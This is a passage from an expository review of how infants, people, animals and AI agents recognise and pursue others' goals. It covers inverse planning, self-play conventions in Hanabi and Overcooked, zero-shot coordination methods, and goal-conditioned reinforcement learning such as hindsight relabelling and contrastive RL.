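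| A shape uses a tool only when it needs to | 67.0 to 79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 |

No network in the table did well on every task. IRENE was the best on three of the five, but it scored close to chance on the task that replicates Woodward's experiment. A high score does not always mean that a network has matched infants, since the 11-month-olds passed only two of six tasks.

The scores also provide little evidence about RL. Stojnić and colleagues left it out because RL agents learn by acting and receiving rewards, and this benchmark only lets them watch. The networks had learned to predict what would happen next, so their failures show that prediction does not guarantee an understanding of goals. They are also small networks from 2021 to 2024. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested agents built on newer vision-language models, which handle both images and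 text, in different cooperative and competitive scenes. Most could not coordinate their movements, gaze and facial expressions into a coherent signal, and even when one agent did, others failed to interpret and react to it. An agent with a separate module for reasoning about other minds succeeded in every condition.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down the street, stops suddenly, turns round and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and set off on her next errand. Several goals can explain the same movements, so an observer needs some way to judge how likely each one is.

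Their proposal is that people run planning in reverse. Planning starts from a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An observer sees the actions and asks which goal would have made them likely. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the actions. It is proportional to the probability that someone with this goal would have acted this way, multiplied by the prior, which is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The observer calculates this product for every candidate goal and scales the results so they add up to 1.

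To find the probability of an action given a goal, the observer assumes that people usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes. The standard way to express this is a softmax over action values:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

Here Q(s, a, g) is the value of action a in state s for someone whose goal is g, and the sum runs over all the actions available in s. The strength β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best one.

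Suppose a partner stands at S on the map and wants to reach either A or B, with equal prior probability. For goal A, the steps to N and M both have a value of 0.9, so the partner is equally likely to take either. For goal B, the step to N has a value of 0.9 and the step to M has a value of 0.729. If β is 10, this difference of 0.171 makes the partner e^1.71, or about 5.5, times as likely to step to N as to M.

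| Partner's step | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Probability of A after the step | Probability of B after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to N | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| S to M | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

A partner who moves to N wants B with a probability of 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.50), or about 0.63. One who moves to M wants A with a probability of about 0.77, so the observer learns more from a step to M. Even if the partner never made a mistake, a step to N could not raise the probability of B above two-thirds, because half of all trips to A also start that way. If the partner were far more careless, with β at 1, the same step would raise the probability of B only to 0.52.

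The observer's prior can matter as much as the partner's action. If the partner had gone to B on three of four earlier trips, the observer might start with a probability of 0.75 for B. A step to M would then leave A and B about equally likely.

An observer needs the action values for both goals to do this calculation. An agent trained only to reach A lacks the values for B. It could learn a separate set of values for every goal a partner might have, or store where the paths lead and calculate the values when it needs them. It could also watch many partners and learn which steps tend to come before which destinations, without needing action values of its own.

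Baker and colleagues suggest that people calculate the values from a model. They propose that the mental machinery people use to build a model of the world and plan with it can also run in reverse to explain what others do. If they are right, a world model helps people pursue new goals and recognise the goals of others.

Baker and colleagues tested the idea with animations of a figure moving through simple mazes. People judged the figure's goal while watching, judged it in hindsight, or predicted what the figure would do next. The researchers compared these answers with versions of the model in which the figure kept one goal, could change its goal, or could have subgoals on the way to a final one. They concluded that people reason roughly as the theory predicts and can adopt different ideas of what a goal is. The mazes were much simpler than real life, and the figure could always see everything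 in them, so the observers never had to consider what it believed.

Inverse planning also does well on the infant benchmark. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of softmax, but their program estimated from the eight introductory videos which object each shape preferred and how efficiently it moved. The program then measured how far the ending changed these estimates, and treated a large change as a sign of surprise. It judged at least 94.9% of the pairs correctly on every task and subtask, and 99.7% on the version of Woodward's experiment.

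This program's designers told it the rules of the grid and gave it the exact position of every object instead of the video. The networks lacked this help, though IRENE used a data file describing each scene. Bortoletto and colleagues left the program's results out of their comparison because the program had also learned to rate endings from artificial data similar to the test. The results show that inverse planning can produce the right expectations when someone supplies a good model of the world, but they don't show that a program can learn such a model from video.

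### Mistaken plans and spoken requests

The toddler who opened the cabinet had just watched the man fail to put his magazines away. The simple softmax model handles some failures of this kind poorly because it treats every mistake as a random slip in a single action. People also make mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead, and they then follow the resulting bad plan quite consistently.

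Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a program that infers a person's goal from their actions. It assumes that the person plans only a few steps at a time, acts on that partial plan and then plans again. The program keeps a collection of guesses, each made up of a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As the person acts, it gives more weight to guesses that match the actions and drops those that don't. It extends a plan only when the person's actions go beyond it, so it doesn't have to compute a complete policy for every possible goal in advance.

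In one test, a character in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The character uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but the program still identifies the gem as the character's goal. An assistant that treated failure as evidence of what someone wanted would misidentify the goal.

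The researchers compared the program with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour and calculates a full policy for each candidate goal. Accuracy is how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing about three-quarters of the actions. Times are averages per step.

| Task | Possible goals | Accuracy, new program | Accuracy, baseline | Seconds, new program | Seconds, baseline |
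|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

*Building machines that better understand human goals* (Gordon, 2020), an MIT news article, sums this up as 75% accuracy at 20 to 150 times the baseline's speed. This summary leaves out the taxi task, where the baseline was faster and, in the end, more accurate. That task has only 125 possible states, few enough for the baseline to work out a full policy for each goal. In the gem and server tasks, the baseline never finished its calculations and did no better than guessing. A version of the baseline that saw all the actions in advance, which no real observer could do, was more accurate than the new program at this point on every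 task.

The program's guesses also resembled people's. Eight people watched 10 sequences from the gem maze, and their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the program's, compared with 0.51 for the baseline version that saw everything in advance. This was a small pilot study, and every task had a short list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses the second limitation with a program that generates candidate goals as it watches. For example, if someone stacks the letter i on the letter n, the program may propose "pink" as the word they want to spell, then check this against their later moves.

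People rarely have to infer each other's goals from actions alone, because they can say what they want. In an experiment by Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*), 120 people watched animations of a human and a robot working together to fetch one of four gems. Half the participants also saw a request from the human to the robot. In one animation, the human could walk straight to the green gem but needed a door opened to reach any of the others. Participants who saw the human ask the robot to unlock the blue door immediately considered the red and green gems less likely. Those who didn't see the request still thought green was possible halfway through, after the robot had picked up the blue key.

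Ying and colleagues' model multiplied the probability of the actions by the probability of the request, which it got from the language model GPT-3. Its goal estimates correlated with people's average judgements at 0.965 when there was a request and 0.925 when there was not. Both the yellow and the blue gem were near the blue door, so participants needed the later movements as well as the request to tell which gem was the goal.

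### Taking up a new goal of one's own

A helper who has recognised a goal still has to pursue it. Experiments on rats since the 1930s have shown that animals learn more about their surroundings than their current rewards require.

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze of 14 junctions once a day and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer mistakes. Another never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food until day 11. On day 12, these rats made about as few mistakes as the rats fed from the start. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned the layout of the maze without showing it until they had a reason to.

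Basic Q-learning behaves differently. If its estimates start at 0, they stay there until the agent finds a reward, so it learns nothing from 10 days of exploration without one. Even after the agent finds food, it needs many more runs before the value spreads back to the entrance. A rat that remembers where each passage leads can work out the whole route after one meal. The unfed rats improved slightly before day 11, so something else, such as being able to leave the maze, may have served as a small reward, but this does not explain the sudden change.

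In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats act with a particular outcome in mind. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones, so that each group came to dislike one kind. When the rats could press the lever again, it produced no pellets. The rats that disliked the earned pellets pressed it less than the others did.

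Because the test delivered no pellets, a rat could not learn during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. It must have combined what it knew about the lever with its new dislike of the food. A Q-learning agent cannot do this, because it would first have to press the lever and get a worse result. This experiment, known as outcome devaluation, is therefore a standard way to tell whether an animal's behaviour depends on its current goal.

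People can also apply what they learned under one reward to another, and they don't always plan from scratch. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans* (2021), Momchil Tomov, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman had people make two choices in a row to reach places that offered different mixtures of resources. The value of each resource changed between rounds, and so did the best destination. The researchers then gave participants new values and compared their choices with the predictions of several algorithms.

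In three exploratory experiments and a larger preregistered one, participants who learned the task appeared to look back at the policies they had learned for earlier rewards and pick the one that best suited the new reward. They tended not to repeat what had worked before, as someone who had stored only one set of action values would, or to calculate the best choice afresh, as someone with a complete model of the task could. The algorithm that fitted their choices uses successor features, which predict what each policy will encounter separately from how much reward that brings.

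This kind of flexibility takes less computation than full planning, but it is limited. Someone who has learned how to reach A and how to reach B can immediately go to whichever becomes more valuable, but may overlook a third place that neither policy leads to. The study also weakens the contrast between human planning and trial-and-error learning, because its participants learned by trial and error, and their flexibility came from what they stored and how they reused it.

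### Habits and misunderstandings

People and animals can also keep doing something after they have stopped wanting its result. Adams showed in 1982 that, in rats, this depends on practice. After 100 rewarded presses, rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than rats that still liked them, but after 500 they pressed about as much. The behaviour had become a habit, which, like a stored action value, does not change when the outcome loses its appeal.

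Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a similar result for people in 2009. Participants pressed buttons to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days did not. But such habits are difficult to produce reliably. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to changes in the outcome's value.

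Baker and colleagues note that the brain seems to have both model-based and model-free systems. Human flexibility is therefore no reason to think that model-free learning is useless to a cooperative partner. A habit saves effort while the goal stays the same, and a person can often override it when the goal changes. The agents in the previous section had no comparable second system to take over.

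Human goal recognition is also less reliable than the experiments with toddlers might suggest. In one of the gem mazes, a character seeking the blue gem picked up a key and then turned back for another key. Before it turned back, the people watching thought the yellow gem was the more likely goal, because they had reasoned soundly from misleading evidence.

People also overestimate how clear their intentions are to others. For a doctoral thesis in 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while someone else tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, so they had trouble imagining how little the taps conveyed. Someone who needs help may similarly not realise that the helper is still guessing.

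## What trial-and-error training learns in cooperative tasks

RL agents usually learn a cooperative task with a fixed set of partners, often copies of themselves, so what they learn may work only with those partners. By contrast, the toddlers who helped a stranger put away his magazines had never practised with him.

### Self-play and private conventions

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing it with copies of itself. RL programs became better than people at chess and go this way. In these competitive games, an opponent's mistakes only help the agent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, point out that in cooperative games a partner's unexpected move can lower the score for both players.

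Self-play also produces less varied experience in cooperative games than in competitive ones. A chess program keeps running into new situations because its copies exploit weaknesses in its current strategy. But once two cooperating copies have found a way to work together, neither gains by trying something else on its own, as *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains.

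Suppose a red agent and a blue agent both start at S on the map, and both earn a reward if they reach A by different routes. Red can go through N and blue through M, or the other way round. If blue happens to take M more often early in training, red earns more by taking N and learns to do so, which makes M even better for blue. In another training run, the agents may settle on the opposite arrangement, with red taking M and blue taking N. If someone pairs the red agent from the first run with the blue agent from the second, both go through N and earn nothing. Each has learned a private convention, a choice that works only with a partner who has learned the matching one.

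Researchers look for private conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs, a test called cross-play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports results from this test in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players can give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and the maximum score is 25. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

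A good cross-play score does not guarantee good play with people. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with a leading self-play agent, which had scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training. With people it averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended early because the team had made three mistakes.

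### Overcooked

The best-known demonstration with people uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. Carroll and colleagues designed five small kitchens that call for different kinds of coordination. They trained some agents by self-play and some in a group of three that learned together. Others learned by trial and error alongside a model of a human player. To build the model, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained it to imitate the play in some of them.

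The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with a second imitation of human play. The researchers had built this imitation from the remaining games, and none of the agents had encountered it before. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents acted as if everyone would walk round in one direction, and kept bumping into a person coming the other way until the person gave up. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot, and would wait for the person to serve soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one.

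Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each paired with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model earned more than both other types in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Their overall advantage over self-play agents was statistically significant (p = 0.01) only after the researchers removed games in which participants made no attempt to cooperate; with those games included, p was 0.06. The advantage was also smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned the agents' habits and worked around them.

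### Partners that always go to one place

In one experiment from *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. After training together for 100,000 episodes, they did this in 48% of test episodes in the run that the paper reports in detail. They had also settled in advance which agent would cover which landmark. In the successful episodes, for example, the third agent covered the third landmark 99% of the time.

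The researchers then teamed each agent with two simple partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving the third landmark free. The table shows how often the team covered all three.

| Landmark left free | With agent 1 | With agent 2 | With agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Second | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Third | 3% | 2% | 78% |

Each agent did better than the original team when its favourite landmark was free, but almost always failed when its least favourite was free, even though its partners' behaviour was extremely easy to predict. Like the agent that followed its partner through the spheres in the wrong order, these agents had learned a habit that worked only with the partners they had trained with.

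The researchers used a linear decoder to predict, from one agent's internal activity, where another would end up. The original agents each had a favourite landmark, so the decoder could score well just by naming it. They therefore used agents trained with a modified method, which shuffled the agents' order in every episode so that none could rely on a particular partner's habits. The decoder was right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and was already better than guessing at the first step.

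Shuffling, a small change that made a fixed division of landmarks impossible, also made the agents about as successful with the fixed partners as with each other. Giving all three agents one shared policy helped with the fixed partners but made the agents much worse with each other. Training several alternative versions of each agent gave them more partners and improved play among the trained agents, but it did not close the gap between their success with each other and with the fixed partners.

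### New partners with the same goal

A partner may be unfamiliar because it pursues a known goal in an unexpected way, such as going to A on the map through M instead of N, or because it has a goal the agent has not dealt with before, such as going to B. Most research on unfamiliar partners keeps the goal the same and studies zero-shot coordination, which means working with a new partner without further training.

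Hu and colleagues developed other-play to stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents agree on one of the nine and score 1 point with their training partner, but strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Strangers do better to choose the 0.9-point lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

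Other-play trains agents to find such choices by maximising

J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' policies and J is their expected return. The symbol φ is a relabelling of the game that leaves its rules unchanged, such as swapping two levers that give the same reward, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. The relabellings swap the nine equal levers with each other, so the agents cannot coordinate on any one of them. The 0.9 lever is never swapped because no other lever gives the same reward, so the agents learn to choose it.

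Other-play shuffles the card colours in Hanabi during training. The table gives average scores for agents trained with and without it. Some of these agents also learned to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play.

| Training | With training partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

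The best agent trained with both additions averaged 15.75 points with the club members. It did better than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on symmetries its designers have identified, so Hanabi agents could still learn to use a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that, in three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with a bot that imitates human play. Its own method, which trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if they came from a fixed reference policy, scored higher with this bot.

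Another weakness of cross-play as a test is that it normally pairs agents trained with the same code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents with 11 competent versions of the code in a cooperative game called Yokai. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, almost the same as the 4.89 for agents from the same version. This supports the usual test, at least for other-play in this game, but it does not show how well the agents would play with people, who have not trained by other-play.

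Preventing bad conventions may still leave agents with no way to agree. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that rewarding agents for keeping their choices more random during training discourages conventions and works very well in Hanabi. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which both this method and other-play fail. Two agents have seven steps to settle on one of five cards, then each picks a card in private. No card stands out, so other-play agents match no more often than chance, even with their training partners.

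People in this position might look at a card and check whether the other person is looking at it too. Benintendi and colleagues built a similar ability into a method called MATE. Each agent receives a map showing which parts of the scene its partner's network weights most heavily. Training also encourages it to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. MATE agents picked the same card as their training partner 87.2% of the time and as a new partner 82.3% of the time. When the researchers removed any one of the attention map, the training on which objects to attend to, or the other-play component, success with new partners fell to chance.

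MATE also had the highest cross-play scores in two harder tasks. When two agents had to collect apples together, MATE scored 0.446, compared with 0.229 for self-play. In a version of Overcooked, only one chef could see the recipe, so the other had to work out the dish from its partner's behaviour, such as which ingredients it carried. MATE scored 132.2, other-play 116.8 and self-play 104.2. Training MATE requires a program that picks out the relevant objects. The experiments paired MATE only with AI partners. A person has no attention map to read, so an agent working with people would need another clue, such as where the person is looking.

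**Varied partners and varied kitchens.** Another approach is to train an agent with many partners. In fictitious co-play, designers train a group of self-play agents and save copies from early, middle and late in training. They then train a new agent to cooperate with all the copies, so it meets unskilled partners as well as skilled ones. This training normally happens in a single kitchen, and the agent's skill does not transfer to others. Jha and colleagues found that agents trained this way scored zero in every one of 100 new kitchens. So did agents trained with E3T, a method that adds random moves to the partner's play and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions.

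Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent in many kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha and colleagues tested this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Their agents trained only with copies of themselves, but the kitchen kept changing. A habit such as "walk to the third square and pick something up" is useless when the layout changes, and the agents seem to have learned more general habits, such as keeping out of each other's way. In cross-play in the five original kitchens, which were new to them, they beat agents that had trained there using the other methods.

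Eighty people then played with the agents in two of these kitchens. The agents trained in many kitchens earned more than the fictitious co-play agents and less than the E3T agents. Even so, participants rated the agents trained in many kitchens as more enjoyable partners and collided with them less often. Training these agents for another 100 million steps in one kitchen improved their play there but made them worse in new ones.

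Agents trained in varied environments can still learn conventions that new partners don't share. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game in which two agents had to meet at either of two locations. Agents trained by self-play with changing locations coped with new locations but did much worse with new partners, because they still had to agree on where to meet. When both the locations and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained by the study's method, which varied both.

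This method first trains several partners in many Overcooked kitchens, then trains a new agent with them and with saved copies from earlier in their training. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, the new agent earned more on average than agents trained with any of the five comparison methods, and participants rated it the most adaptable.

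The agent also adjusted to its partner's ability. In one situation, it was carrying an onion and could add it to the nearest pot, which held one onion, or to a pot further away, which held two. With a skilled partner, it tended to use the nearest pot and leave the partner to add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to go to the further pot and complete the soup itself. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the agent's internal activity how far its partner had got in training, and their accuracy improved as an episode went on. They found that this activity tracked the partner's general skill better than its specific intentions.

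### Partners with different goals

All these chefs earn points for the same soups. A person may want something else, and practice with varied partners does not necessarily prepare an agent for that. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes more steps to make than onion soup. The training partners in fictitious co-play all learn to make onion soup because it earns more. A person who dislikes onions may want to make tomato soup, and the trained agent then spoils the plan. The paper recommends including training partners with preferences that the game's reward does not favour.

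*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* gives the agent and its partner separate rewards. In its simpler game, four corner tiles give a reward only if both agents reach the same one, and each corner is worth 1 to some agents and nothing to others. An agent that goes alone to the centre tile gets 0.2. The agent receives a slightly noisy signal of its partner's goals. If no corner is worth 1 to both, the agent should go to the centre.

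An agent trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, chose the right tile in fewer than 30% of these episodes. Agents using two methods that add a model of the partner did better, but they too sometimes went to corners where nobody would join them. In a harder game, where the agents collected apples, oranges and plums, all three types of agent also went after fruit that earned them nothing.

The paper's method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from carrying it out. It starts with recordings of simple hand-written agents. A network sorts short stretches of these recordings into types of goal, without labels, and learns to imitate the actions for each type. The agent then uses RL only to learn which goal to choose. In the fruit game, GRILL agents pursued goals that were both rewarding and achievable more than 90% of the time, whether or not their partner shared their goals. They received more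 reward than the other agents in both games. However, they often chose fruit they could collect alone when a shared goal would have brought more reward, and in the fruit game they did so slightly more often than the other agents.

Another version of the agent also learned to predict its partner's actions. This raised the average return by only 5.5% when the agent had a clear signal of its partner's goals, but by 95.2% when the signal was very noisy and 142.6% when there was no signal. The agent had apparently learned to infer something about its partner's goals from the partner's behaviour when it had no better source.

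Agents can also learn to tell each other their goals. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) studied pairs of agents that choose their own goals for practice. Some of the goals need both agents, like opening a door with two locks when each agent can carry only one key. If each agent picks from ten goals at random, they choose the same one only a tenth of the time, so they rarely practise together. The agents did not master all the goals this way, but they did when the researchers made sure both pursued the same goal.

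The researchers then let one agent choose a goal and send a message before each episode, and let the other choose its goal after receiving the message. The messages had no meaning at first, but the agents learned from their own rewards to use them to agree on goals. They did as well as pairs whose goals were matched by a central controller. But the meanings they settled on are another private convention, which a newcomer would have to learn.

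### Whether trial and error is the obstacle

Trial and error doesn't seem to be what makes self-play agents poor partners for people, because an agent that planned instead had a similar problem. Carroll and colleagues built this planner for two of their kitchens. It used an exact model of the kitchen to calculate a nearly optimal plan for both chefs, and it updated the plan after every move. It did even better with itself than the RL agents did with themselves, but its score also fell sharply when it was paired with the imitation of human play, partly because its plans assumed that its partner would move as efficiently as possible.

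The planner did better when the researchers gave it an exact model of its partner, but it often got stuck in a loop when they gave it an imperfect model of human players. Their best RL agents had trained with that same imperfect model and learned to work well with human players. An agent that knows how a task works therefore still needs to know how its partner behaves, and trial and error can teach it to cooperate if its training partners are realistic enough.

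The Overcooked results also count against part of the premise that trial and error on a fixed reward teaches neither goal recognition nor goal flexibility. The reward for serving soup never changed, yet agents trained with varied partners and kitchens could work with new partners in unfamiliar kitchens. However, these agents became flexible about how to reach a goal, not about which goal to pursue.

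The evidence is weaker where partners' goals vary. The PPO agent failed at the tile game even though its partners' goals varied and it received a signal of those goals, so variety alone was not enough. GRILL did better, but it had learned by imitation how to carry out each goal and used trial and error only to choose between goals. It also learned when its partner's goals were useful for earning its own reward, which is not the same as helping the partner. The Overcooked chef that cannot see the recipe comes closer to helping, because it learns from a shared reward to make the dish its partner knows about. But it has very few dishes to choose from, whereas a Minecraft building assistant may have to help with any house the player has in mind.

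## Policies that take the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as an input. A building assistant needs such a policy because it would never finish learning a separate one for every possible house. On the map, the same policy steps from N to A when g is A and from N to B when g is B. The reward also depends on g, which changes between episodes.

### From one table to one network

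An early version of the idea appears in *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which presents an algorithm called DG-learning. It has no reward function. Instead it estimates DG(s, a, g), the number of steps the agent can expect to need to reach g if it takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy. After every step, it corrects the estimate:

DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) DG(s, a, g) + α [ 1 + min DG(s′, a′, g) ]

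The 1 is for the step just taken, and "min" is the lowest estimate in the new state s′, or 0 if s′ is the goal.

This correction is valid for any goal, including goals the agent was not heading for. Suppose the agent is looking for A and steps from N to B. With B as the goal, the estimate for this step moves towards 1. If the agent already estimates that A is two steps from B, then with A as the goal, the estimate moves towards 3. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, calls this all-goals updating and reports that DG-learning with it needed about a tenth as much data as Q-learning to reach changing goals.

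The drawback is the size of the table, which grows with the square of the number of places. The map has 10 possible steps and five possible goals, so its table has 50 entries, but a grid of 10,000 squares with four actions needs 400 million. Kaelbling reduced the number of entries by having the agent aim for a series of landmarks until it was near its goal. The agent learned faster at first but ended up with slightly worse routes.

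A neural network can replace the table. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) trained networks to estimate V(s, g), the return an agent can expect from state s if it pursues goal g. One part of the network turns the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and another turns the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The network then multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results to get the value. If it learns similar lists for similar goals, it can also estimate values for goals it wasn't trained on.

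In a small grid world with lava, Schaul and colleagues gave the network the correct values for a random half of the goals, and its estimates for the other half were useful. It did much worse when the new goals were all in one unfamiliar place. After training on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, it scored 24% for goals in the fourth room, on a scale where 0% is random movement and 100% is the best possible policy.

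Training on some goals did at least reduce the number of samples needed to learn new ones. In another lava world, a network trained this way needed about 1,000 samples to do well on new goals, compared with 100,000 for a network starting from scratch.

### Learning from failed runs

An untrained agent rarely reaches a distant goal, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time and has to match a target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that starts by flipping bits at random will almost never hit the target.

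Their solution, hindsight relabelling, stores a failed run a second time as a success for whatever it did achieve. Suppose an agent on the map has two steps to get from S to A, but it goes to N and then to B. It first stores both steps with A as the goal and a reward of 0 for each. It then stores the same steps with B, where the run ended, as the goal and recalculates the rewards.

| Step | Goal | Reward |
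|---|---|---|
| S to N | A | 0 |
| N to B | A | 0 |
| S to N | B | 0 |
| N to B | B | 1 |

The agent now trains on all four records with Q-learning. If every estimate starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the last record raises the value of N–B for goal B to 0.5. The next time the agent trains on the third record, the value of S–N for goal B rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. So the agent has started to learn the way to B from a run in which it was looking for A.

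This works only if the training algorithm can learn from actions that the agent chose for a different purpose, as Q-learning can. The designer also has to supply a rule that takes any state and finds a goal which that state satisfies. On the map this is easy, because each place is a goal.

With hindsight relabelling, a Q-learning network solved the bit problem for rows of up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it. Andrychowicz and colleagues then tried three tasks with a simulated robot arm: pushing a box to a target on a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a target in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to the target. A standard algorithm learned none of the tasks without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. The researchers did make the third task easier by starting half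 the training episodes with the box already in the gripper.

The researchers also ran the pick-up policy on a real arm, where it succeeded in two of five attempts. The policy had trained with exact positions, but the real system had to estimate the box's position from camera images. After they retrained it with random errors in the positions, it succeeded in all five.

Even when only one goal mattered, the agent learned faster if it practised many, with the target moving between runs. More detailed rewards did not help. When the arm was rewarded for bringing the object closer to the target, it failed at all three tasks, and in some experiments it learned not to touch the object at all.

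### Goal-reaching by comparison

Contrastive RL needs no reward from the designer. The agent learns to tell which states its actions lead to by comparing them with states from unrelated runs. A network turns each state and action into one list of numbers and each goal into another, and the score f(s, a, g) is higher the closer the two lists are. For each stored step, the network has to pick out a state that came later in the same run from a set of decoys. Its training minimises

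loss = −log [ exp f(s, a, g) / Σ exp f(s, a, g′) ]

Here g is the state that came later, and the sum runs over g and the decoys. Suppose one run went S–M–A and another went S–N–B. For the step from S to M, A is g and B is a decoy. If the network scores A at 2 and B at 0, the fraction in brackets is 0.88, and further training pushes it towards 1. Meanwhile, the policy learns to choose the actions that score highest for the goal it receives.

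In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that this method works much better with deeper networks. RL researchers usually use two to five layers. Wang and colleagues compared four layers with up to 64 on 10 simulated tasks and measured how much of each test the agent spent near its goal. Agents with deeper networks spent two to five times as long near the goal when moving objects with a robot arm, over 20 times as long in some long mazes and over 50 times as long in tasks with a humanoid body. The deeper networks beat five other goal-conditioned methods on eight of the 10 tasks. In the other two, both humanoid mazes, one older method learned faster at first, but the deep networks eventually caught up.

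Some of the improvement came in sudden jumps. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze, an agent with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall that was in its way.

The researchers also tested goals further away than any the agent had practised. They trained a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze with goals at most 3 units from its starting point, then gave it goals up to about 6 units away. On the map, this would be like practising only single steps and then having to get from S to B. Networks with four layers reached only the nearest new goals, while those with 64 sometimes reached the furthest. In a similar maze, the shallow network rated places by their straight-line distance from the goal, even through a wall, whereas the deep one rated them by the route around it, which may explain the difference.

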